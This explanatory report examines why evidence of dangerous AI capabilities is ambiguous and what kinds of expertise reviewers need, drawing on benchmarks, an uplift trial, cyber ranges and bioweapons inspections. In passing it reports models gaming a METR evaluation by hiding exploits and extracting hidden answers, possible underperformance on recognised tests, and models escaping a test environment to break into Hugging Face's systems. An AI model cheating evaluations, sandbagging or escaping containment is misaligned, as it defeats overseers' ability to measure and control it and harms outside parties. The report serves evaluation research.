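# Who should judge ambiguous evidence that an AI system has dangerous capabilities

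## What makes evidence of a dangerous AI capability ambiguous?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with a dangerous virus. These tests are called capability evaluations, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a system and how tightly to guard it. The results are often ambiguous, meaning that competent people can disagree about whether the same result shows a dangerous capability. Someone then has to decide, and this report calls anyone who does so a "reviewer", whether they are inside the developer or outside it.

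Much of what an AI system can do is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. For example, the same explanation of a software flaw helps people who want to repair it or exploit it. Weapons inspectors and intelligence analysts have faced a similar difficulty when deciding whether a fermenter or a shipment of metal tubes belonged to a weapons programme or to ordinary industry.

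### How a capability evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways someone could use the system to do harm. They then design proxy tasks, because they can't carry out the actual harm as a test, and try to get the system to do them. If it succeeds, the developer acts, for example by withholding the system. If it fails, people assume it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

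A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. For example, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Some thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with other available help. If a third of novices finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine and half finish it with the AI system, the difference is the uplift. A high score by the system alone does not establish that it gives people any uplift. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a system's best performance by rewording instructions, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training it further.

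### False alarms and misses

A reviewer can raise a false alarm by concluding that a system has a dangerous capability it lacks, or can miss a capability it has. False alarms keep useful tools from people and make them more likely to ignore the next warning. A miss can give the public access to a dangerous tool. Requiring more proof that a capability is present reduces false alarms but increases misses, and requiring less does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both. Developers sometimes choose to risk a false alarm by applying a capability threshold's safeguards when they cannot rule out that a system has crossed it, a practice called precautionary activation.

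Misses are hard to exclude because a clean result can weigh very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, put numbers on this. Take two hypotheses about a system: that it produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, or on one in 2,000. If testers try *n* prompts and see no harm, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis shrink by the factor

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ

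With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, the factor is 0.77. A reviewer who started at even odds would go from 50 percent to about 44 percent belief in the worse hypothesis. Rarer harms require more prompts. Halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts when the higher rate is one in 100 and, by the same formula, about 139,000 when it is one in 100,000. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, and it concerns how often a system produces harm. Kaur argues that a clean result, however long the test, is close to no evidence about whether the system *could* produce harm under some other method of elicitation.

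Better elicitation is a more efficient remedy than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign would draw harmful output from a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed attempt then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous systems gives no evidence, so a high "attack success rate" on its own doesn't distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one.

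### Weak elicitation

Evaluations most often miss a dangerous capability because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to find it, or didn't know how. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test items. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a class of memory flaws. Another team then ran the same model inside a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it had several. The 5 percent score had greatly understated what the model could do.

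Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set only a lower bound on ability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as "just a claim about a testing configuration".

The position is somewhat better than this suggests for misuse by people, because evaluators need only get more out of the system than an attacker could, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations fall short of it, and a state's attackers may well be better than the evaluators. Models can also underperform on tests that they recognise as tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI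 researcher Dan Selsam warning that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

### Questions the system has already seen, and questions that are wrong

Contamination, by contrast, can cause false alarms. If test questions or their answers were in a system's training data, a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a set of 500 programming problems, each of which pairs a real fault report from an open-source project with hidden tests that check the system's repair. The auditors used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some items. Another OpenAI model had solved 31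 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that was required by the hidden tests but not explicitly by the problem statement.

Those problems were nearly impossible because they were faulty, and the same audit tried to measure how many such faults there were. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems (27.6 percent), which they picked because an earlier model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every reported fault. They found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems. This means that at least 16 percent of the full 500 are faulty, but it does not show that most of them are. The selection also favoured faults that make a system look weaker than it is. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the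 problem never specified, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. An audit of failed problems can hardly find the opposite fault, tests so lax that a wrong answer passes.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. Only those 286 were examined closely. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Software engineers, five per task, found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that "about 30 percent" of the tasks were broken, a figure that would rise if the filter missed any faulty ones. The reviews also differed on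 what was wrong. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

Errors in this benchmark can make models look either less or more capable than they are. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Lax tests would explain some of this, and so would copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

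Even mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, though answers in mathematics are supposed to be beyond dispute. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the count had risen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected set, while the ranking stayed much the same. The old version was therefore a decent guide to which system was stronger but a poor guide to how strong any of them was, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

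None of these benchmarks tests for a weapon or an attack, although OpenAI does use coding results in decisions under its safety framework. They matter here because they had flaws despite expert review. Experts had checked the FrontierMath problems, and three engineers had reviewed every item in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024.

### Missing baselines, and one evaluation with three answers

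A score means little without a human comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, builds this comparison into its unit of measurement, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended, and systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

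To get the number, METR runs a system six times on each of its tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *b* the steepness of the fall and *h* the horizon. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half.

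So the horizon depends on *t*, which METR mostly doesn't know for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The times for the rest are estimates. Horizon estimates also shifted with the revision, with GPT-5's going from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random noise between runs, and in small part to the new software on which it ran the tests. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026) in the same month, listed other choices that affect the horizon, including the skill of the people timed and the type of average. Using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean would lengthen the average human times by about 25 percent.

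These variations are small compared with what METR (2026) reported on June 26 in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that OpenAI family. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score such runs.

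| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | not given |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure reflects the fact that it did not do the work. But this also assumes that the model could not have done the work, and it may have been able to without the shortcut. Discarding such runs avoids that assumption but removes several of the most informative long tasks entirely, and the resulting interval, which extends to 11,400 hours (between five and six working years), is too wide to be useful. Counting cheating as success takes the passed test at face value. The success curve then does not drop to one half anywhere near the tasks in the suite, and the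 estimate is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when a person puts on boots, in which case the sensible response is to doubt the scale. The lowest figure would put the model about level with one already on the market, and the highest would put it nearly seven working weeks higher.

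METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend across models. That seems reasonable, but the evidence came from outside the test METR had set out to run. A reviewer worried about intrusion skills might also interpret the cheating differently, because extracting hidden source code from a test environment fails the assigned task but is also some evidence of those skills.

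### From passing a test to causing harm

Even when the questions are sound, the elicitation is strong and the run is honest, a test measures only a proxy for real-world capability. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored, and METR has found that systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Real projects also draw on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

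Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system may do better in the world than in the test, because an unrestricted setting offers routes that the evaluators never tried. This gap should therefore not be treated as a safety margin. A proxy supports a claim of safety only if nobody can do the dangerous thing while failing the proxy, and knowing that requires understanding the routes to harm at least as well as an attacker does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that evaluation reports state the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk, along with the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success.

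Interpreting a success also requires such assumptions, although Barnett and Thiergart hold that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability. A program could consist only of a look-up table containing the exact answer a dangerous system would give to each question in a biological-weapons evaluation, and nothing else. It would get a perfect score but be useless to a terrorist. A reviewer who saw only the questions and answers could not distinguish it from a system with real command of virology. Treating the score as a sign of danger therefore assumes that the system would also perform well on questions outside the evaluation.

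No current AI system is just a look-up table of stored answers, and for most systems it is fair to assume that a correct answer reflects the ability being tested. This assumption can still fail for particular items, as it did when models recited repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and the obvious check is to use new questions. A low score can also mislead. A system that recognised test questions and passed them to a harmless component would fail every item but keep its dangerous abilities. In either case, a reviewer's interpretation of the score depends partly on background beliefs, so two reviewers with different beliefs can disagree about the same score without either having misread it.

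Those beliefs draw on three kinds of knowledge. Measurement knowledge is knowing how people test AI systems and how the tests mislead. Hazard knowledge is knowing the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or network intrusion. Threat knowledge is knowing which actors might do harm, what they already have and what stops them.

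## What does a reviewer have to know to read the evidence?

In biology, people who know about measurement, hazards or threats can each read the same evidence differently. The two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. The best AI systems outscore every expert who has taken a demanding written virology test. But in an eight-week laboratory study, novices with AI systems completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

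### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or an AI system can solve practical problems in virology lab work. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published when the test launched. The original version has 322 questions. Each presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover dual-use methods, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

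Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the questions in a virology test were meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet, and that many of them rely on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own sub-areas.

A reader without measurement knowledge might conclude from this that the virologists knew little or that the questions were bad. But the scoring is harsh. In the current format, each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download), writes the score as

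accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*]

where *N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set that the test-taker selected. The bracket counts as 1 if the two sets match exactly and as 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently. The expert will get the whole question right 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, of the time. Someone who is right about 90 percent of the statements will get 53 percent of such questions. So a system can double an expert's score with a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

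Models already outscored most of the virologists when the test came out, and their scores have risen since. The tracking site TakeOverBench lists 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Biological weapons development*. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, more than any of its human experts had scored. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI's later figures come from a revised test.

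| Version of the test | Model | Score | Expert average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 322 questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 22.1% |
| Original | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 22.1% |
| Revised in July 2026, 107 text-only questions | Beam | 52% | 21.1% |
| Revised, text-only | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has a higher score than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two models. Reflection AI left out the 172 questions in the revised version that need images, so its figures don't measure how well a model interprets a photograph of a failed experiment.

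Refusals can also distort a score. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If an evaluator counted the refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would get a low score that mostly reflected its refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Formatting can distort scores too. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which the scoring software then treated as missing. It removed the dollar sign before scoring.

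### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems help people do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

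Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

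The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled results across all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. People with AI also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

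### How three specialists would read the pair

An AI evaluator would distrust two conclusions that a reader with no specialist knowledge could draw. One is that the VCT shows AI systems can now guide anyone through dangerous laboratory work, and the other is that the trial shows they can't help at all.

An evaluator most needs to know that the trial's main result rests on nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated that, at the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. An evaluator would therefore not conclude from the lack of a significant difference that AI had no effect.

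Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a stricter way to claim safety from such a trial. They define uplift as a ratio,

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

so that *U* = 1 means no uplift. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an uplift would be worrying, and then run an equivalence test, which asks whether the data exclude an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues' main comparison gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. Whether a doubling is worrying depends on who might attempt an attack and how often, and statistics can't answer that.

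An evaluator would also notice that the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and that the participants may not have used them as well as they could have. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result much.

A virologist would look at which tasks people failed and why. The AI group got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, though, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and participants with AI requested the correct materials about as often as those without it. A trained biologist might spot such an error before ordering anything, but a novice may have no way of recognising it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise partly explains the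 gap between the benchmark and the trial, because virologists wrote the VCT's questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know to use.

Reviewers who know the hazard can also find things that a benchmark score leaves out. Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found that its refusals sometimes contained part of the answer, which only someone who knew the answer could notice. When they asked it to plan experiments for a given set of samples, its proposals largely matched an unpublished study that had actually followed. It also once misread a paper and defended the mistake until an expert pointed it out.

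Knowledge of the hazard can also make a result less alarming. In SecureBio's testing, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals set a record on a task about evading the screening systems that companies use when they make DNA to order. SecureBio's scientists recognised the method as a known one that would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out, which a reader could not have learned from the record alone.

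A threat analyst would ask whose chances the trial had measured. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an attack becomes feasible once an attacker has enough resources. Attackers start with different resources, and AI can add to them, but it can't supply some, such as materials and a laboratory. The trial's participants started with little knowledge, but the researchers gave them the laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to find, so the trial could overstate what a novice could do alone.

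It could also understate the danger from people who know more. SecureBio guesses in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first people to misuse AI for biological harm would be people who could almost do it already, not complete novices. If that is right, the benchmark and the trial may be compatible, because a system that answers hard questions posed in expert language could be of little use to an undergraduate but of considerable use to a trained biologist with a gap in one technique. SecureBio's scientists reported "meaningful expert uplift" from GPT-5.6 Sol on dual-use tasks, although they still had to correct its judgement. They based this on their impressions from conversations, without a control group.

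CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. A reviewer needs measurement knowledge to interpret this figure, because the same odds ratio can correspond to different increases in the success rate. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 percent of the AI group did, or 3.4 times as many. If half had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82 percent, or 1.6 times as many. A threat analyst would add that writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

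### Tacit knowledge as the disputed point

People who find the VCT alarming and people who find the trial reassuring disagree mainly about tacit knowledge. Biosecurity specialists have long taken comfort in the idea that working with viruses requires such knowledge, which people usually pick up by working beside someone more experienced. The VCT tries to test this knowledge directly. If an experimenter can learn from a model why a culture died, the model may be able to stand in for the experienced colleague.

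Hong and colleagues object that a written test can't measure the part of tacit knowledge that depends on manual and visual skill. Their participants' opinions support this. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

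But some of the trial's results count against the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. The researchers expected novices to find it hard without a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. In the DNA assembly task, the models often made mistakes about things that can be written down, such as which sequence to use, and better models could correct those mistakes. The trial therefore gives a reviewer only partial support for the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public.

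### Intrusion into computer networks

Cybersecurity evaluators can run tests that are much closer to the real harm, because an attack on a simulated network uses the same software as an attack on a real one. The usual tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or machine to find a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But the puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence.

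AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

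An evaluator would first question whether the AI system became twice as good at taking over a company's network in a month. Many readers would conclude that it did, and that it can take over such a network. With ten attempts per version, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 successes with about 26 to 88 percent, so the ranges overlap heavily. The newer version's success in a simulation that no model had completed before is better evidence of progress than the increase from 3 to 6 successes.

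A practitioner would want to know who was defending the network, and the answer is nobody. The range had no active defenders and no defensive tools, and nothing happened to an attacker who set off an alert. AISI acknowledged these limits itself. How much they matter depends on how often an attacker would get caught, as a simple calculation shows. If defenders have an independent chance *d* of detecting and expelling the attacker at each of *n* steps, the chance of success falls from *s* to

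*s* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.6, *n* = 32 and *d* = 0.05, the result is about 12 percent. Real detection is less uniform than this, and a skilled intruder may need far fewer than 32 noisy steps, but even occasional detection can make a long attack fail. A practitioner would also ask how the attacker first got in, whether the flaws it exploited were publicly known, and whether a company's ordinary maintenance would have fixed them.

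*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports separate scores for some of these abilities. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent, and its score for evasion rose from 51 to 52 percent. A practitioner would see that evasion, the skill most relevant to a defended network, had hardly changed, which a reader who averaged the three scores would miss. Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets but still judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

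Threat knowledge explains why both statements can be true. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to beat that ministry's defences, but a criminal gang that wants a ransom can attack whichever company is weakest. At a 12 percent chance of success per company, a gang that tried 20 companies would have a more than 90 percent chance of getting into at least one. So a practitioner could be right to discount the AISI result for a well-defended bank but wrong to apply the same discount to the whole economy.

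The absence of visible damage is hard to interpret for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That may mean that the benchmarks overstate the danger, that safeguards worked, or that criminals had not yet changed their methods. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models used a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems. This shows that they could complete such a chain against at least one real company, but not that they could do so against every company.

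### Automated AI research

A system that could do AI research by itself might speed up the development of even more capable systems, so developers set thresholds for this ability. For this hazard, the people who know how to test AI systems are largely also the subject experts, because AI research is their own field. They can still misread the evidence if they don't know the particular research question.

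In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual evidence on this question is poor. Most evaluations use narrow tasks that a computer can check, which excludes open-ended research. Others use blind peer review of AI-written papers, but reviewers are overworked and their verdicts vary a lot by chance. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the output. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

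The papers were unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results because neither made substantial progress on the research question.

A general reader who saw six days of unattended work, with functioning code and completed experiments, could easily take it for research. The original authors had worked on the same questions, so they could judge whether the experiments addressed them. A software engineer could confirm that the code worked, but experiments can run perfectly without answering the question. Even another AI researcher might need weeks with the problem to see that these hadn't answered much.

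Two papers are a small sample, and people who have answered a question in their own way may undervalue a different approach. The result still shows why a good score on engineering tasks shouldn't count as evidence of general research ability. METR's time horizons mainly measure the part of the work that the agents in this study could already do.

Threat knowledge is unusual in this field because the actor who matters most is the developer itself. A reviewer needs to know how the developer's research staff spend their time and what holds them up. If engineering takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and agents reduce that part to nothing, the project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when *f* is 50 percent and five times as fast when it is 80 percent. Agents that can't answer a research question could therefore still speed up research substantially, and a reader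 who took the paper's verdict as simple reassurance would overlook this. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and experiments have to wait for computing power.

### Can better reporting replace specialist knowledge?

To make this kind of evidence easier for outsiders to use, an essay by the evaluator SecureBio ranks four kinds of evidence about biological risk from AI. Theoretical arguments rank lowest. They drew attention and money to the problem but rarely persuade sceptics. Next come evaluations of the model alone, followed by trials that measure whether a model helps people do better in a real laboratory. Incidents and near misses would be the strongest evidence, though investigators would still struggle to prove that the attacker needed the AI. SecureBio regards demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a model, as a way to present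 evidence, so it doesn't rank them separately.

The ranking reflects cost as well as persuasiveness. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough trial costs millions and can't be repeated for every new model. SecureBio makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but the cost difference is real. SecureBio also warns that people may read a poorly designed trial as showing no risk when it couldn't have detected one.

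The Hong trial should not override the VCT, even though trials rank above benchmarks, because few of its participants succeeded and the models were old. An outsider who applied the ranking mechanically would miss this. SecureBio suggests a better way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could go through a trial's records to find where a model's help was inadequate, then check whether newer models still fail benchmark questions about the same step. They could start with the wrong DNA sequences in the Hong trial. A biologist would have to decide which benchmark question corresponds to which laboratory failure.

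In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard with 28 criteria for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover, among other things, which threat a test concerns, how the developers elicited the model's abilities, how human experts scored and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

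Under one criterion, developers should say which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example, a developer declares in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, and more testing is then needed.

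A generalist with a good report may not need a specialist, because much of the specialist knowledge in the examples above appeared in the evaluators' own publications. AISI disclosed that its network had no defenders. Hong and colleagues calculated how little their trial could detect, and Reflection AI warned that its VCT scores don't measure laboratory work. A careful generalist who read these statements would avoid the worst misreadings. Medicine has long used reporting standards for clinical trials, which help readers who could never run a trial themselves.

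But a report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions. They had five people score two existing model reports to check that readers would apply the standard consistently. This tested whether people agree on what a report contains, but not whether they would interpret the contents correctly.

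Thresholds don't remove the need for judgement either. A generalist can check that a developer kept to its 60 percent cut-off, but needs a virologist to say whether 60 was the right number. Such cut-offs are most useful for weak models, because a low score on an easy test can rule out a capability. Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models on SecureBio's human pathogen test. All of them beat the expert reference of 31 percent, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent, and Beam scored highest. Reflection AI nevertheless judged that Beam had a "Limited" effect on biological risk. That judgement may be right, but a reader can't confirm or refute it from the scores, because it depends on what other models already offer an attacker and what obstacles the attacker would still face.

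A generalist also can't easily notice what a report leaves out. SecureBio remarked that GPT-5.6 Sol's screening evasion would be inconvenient in practice, which changed the meaning of a record score. If SecureBio had left this out, a reader without hazard knowledge would have had no reason to ask whether the evasion was practical. When the reporting is good, a generalist can catch a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence in the report, but not one that seems supported only because the report omits a fact.

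Developers will leave out some facts on purpose, because a full description of a biological test could help the people the test is meant to guard against. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold hazardous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The public can read that statement, but only the specialists who saw the details can judge whether the test was any good.

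## How have inspectors and analysts misread evidence of biological weapons?

In the best-documented disputes about biological weapons, people with relevant training usually examined the evidence, but some drew the wrong conclusion and others failed to persuade the officials they reported to. Expertise is absent when nobody involved has the knowledge the evidence calls for, overruled when a suitable expert reads the evidence correctly but the people who decide don't heed the expert, and mistaken when suitable experts reach the wrong conclusion.

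Recruiting a specialist addresses only errors caused by a lack of expertise. Showing that the right expert would have prevented a failure requires a record of who took part and what they knew. People sometimes make public statements they know are false, and those aren't misreadings.

### Why equipment doesn't reveal its purpose

A fermenter is a closed vessel in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) points out that factories use fermenters to make medicines, dairy products, alcohol, solvents and biofuels, and could use the same equipment to make biological weapons. These factories also have few outward features that a satellite could detect.

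The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but allows states to keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. An inspector who finds such microbes still has to work out what they are for. *Annotation to Germ Gambits* (Smithson, 2011), the notes to a book about UN inspections, quotes the scholar Marie Chevrier, who held that for a range of quantities "a judgment of the intent of the possessor is inescapable".

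Inspectors usually approach this by looking for mismatches between a plant and its declared purpose. The arithmetic of odds that Kaur applied to clean test results also works here:

odds after = odds before × P(feature | weapons plant) / P(feature | civilian plant)

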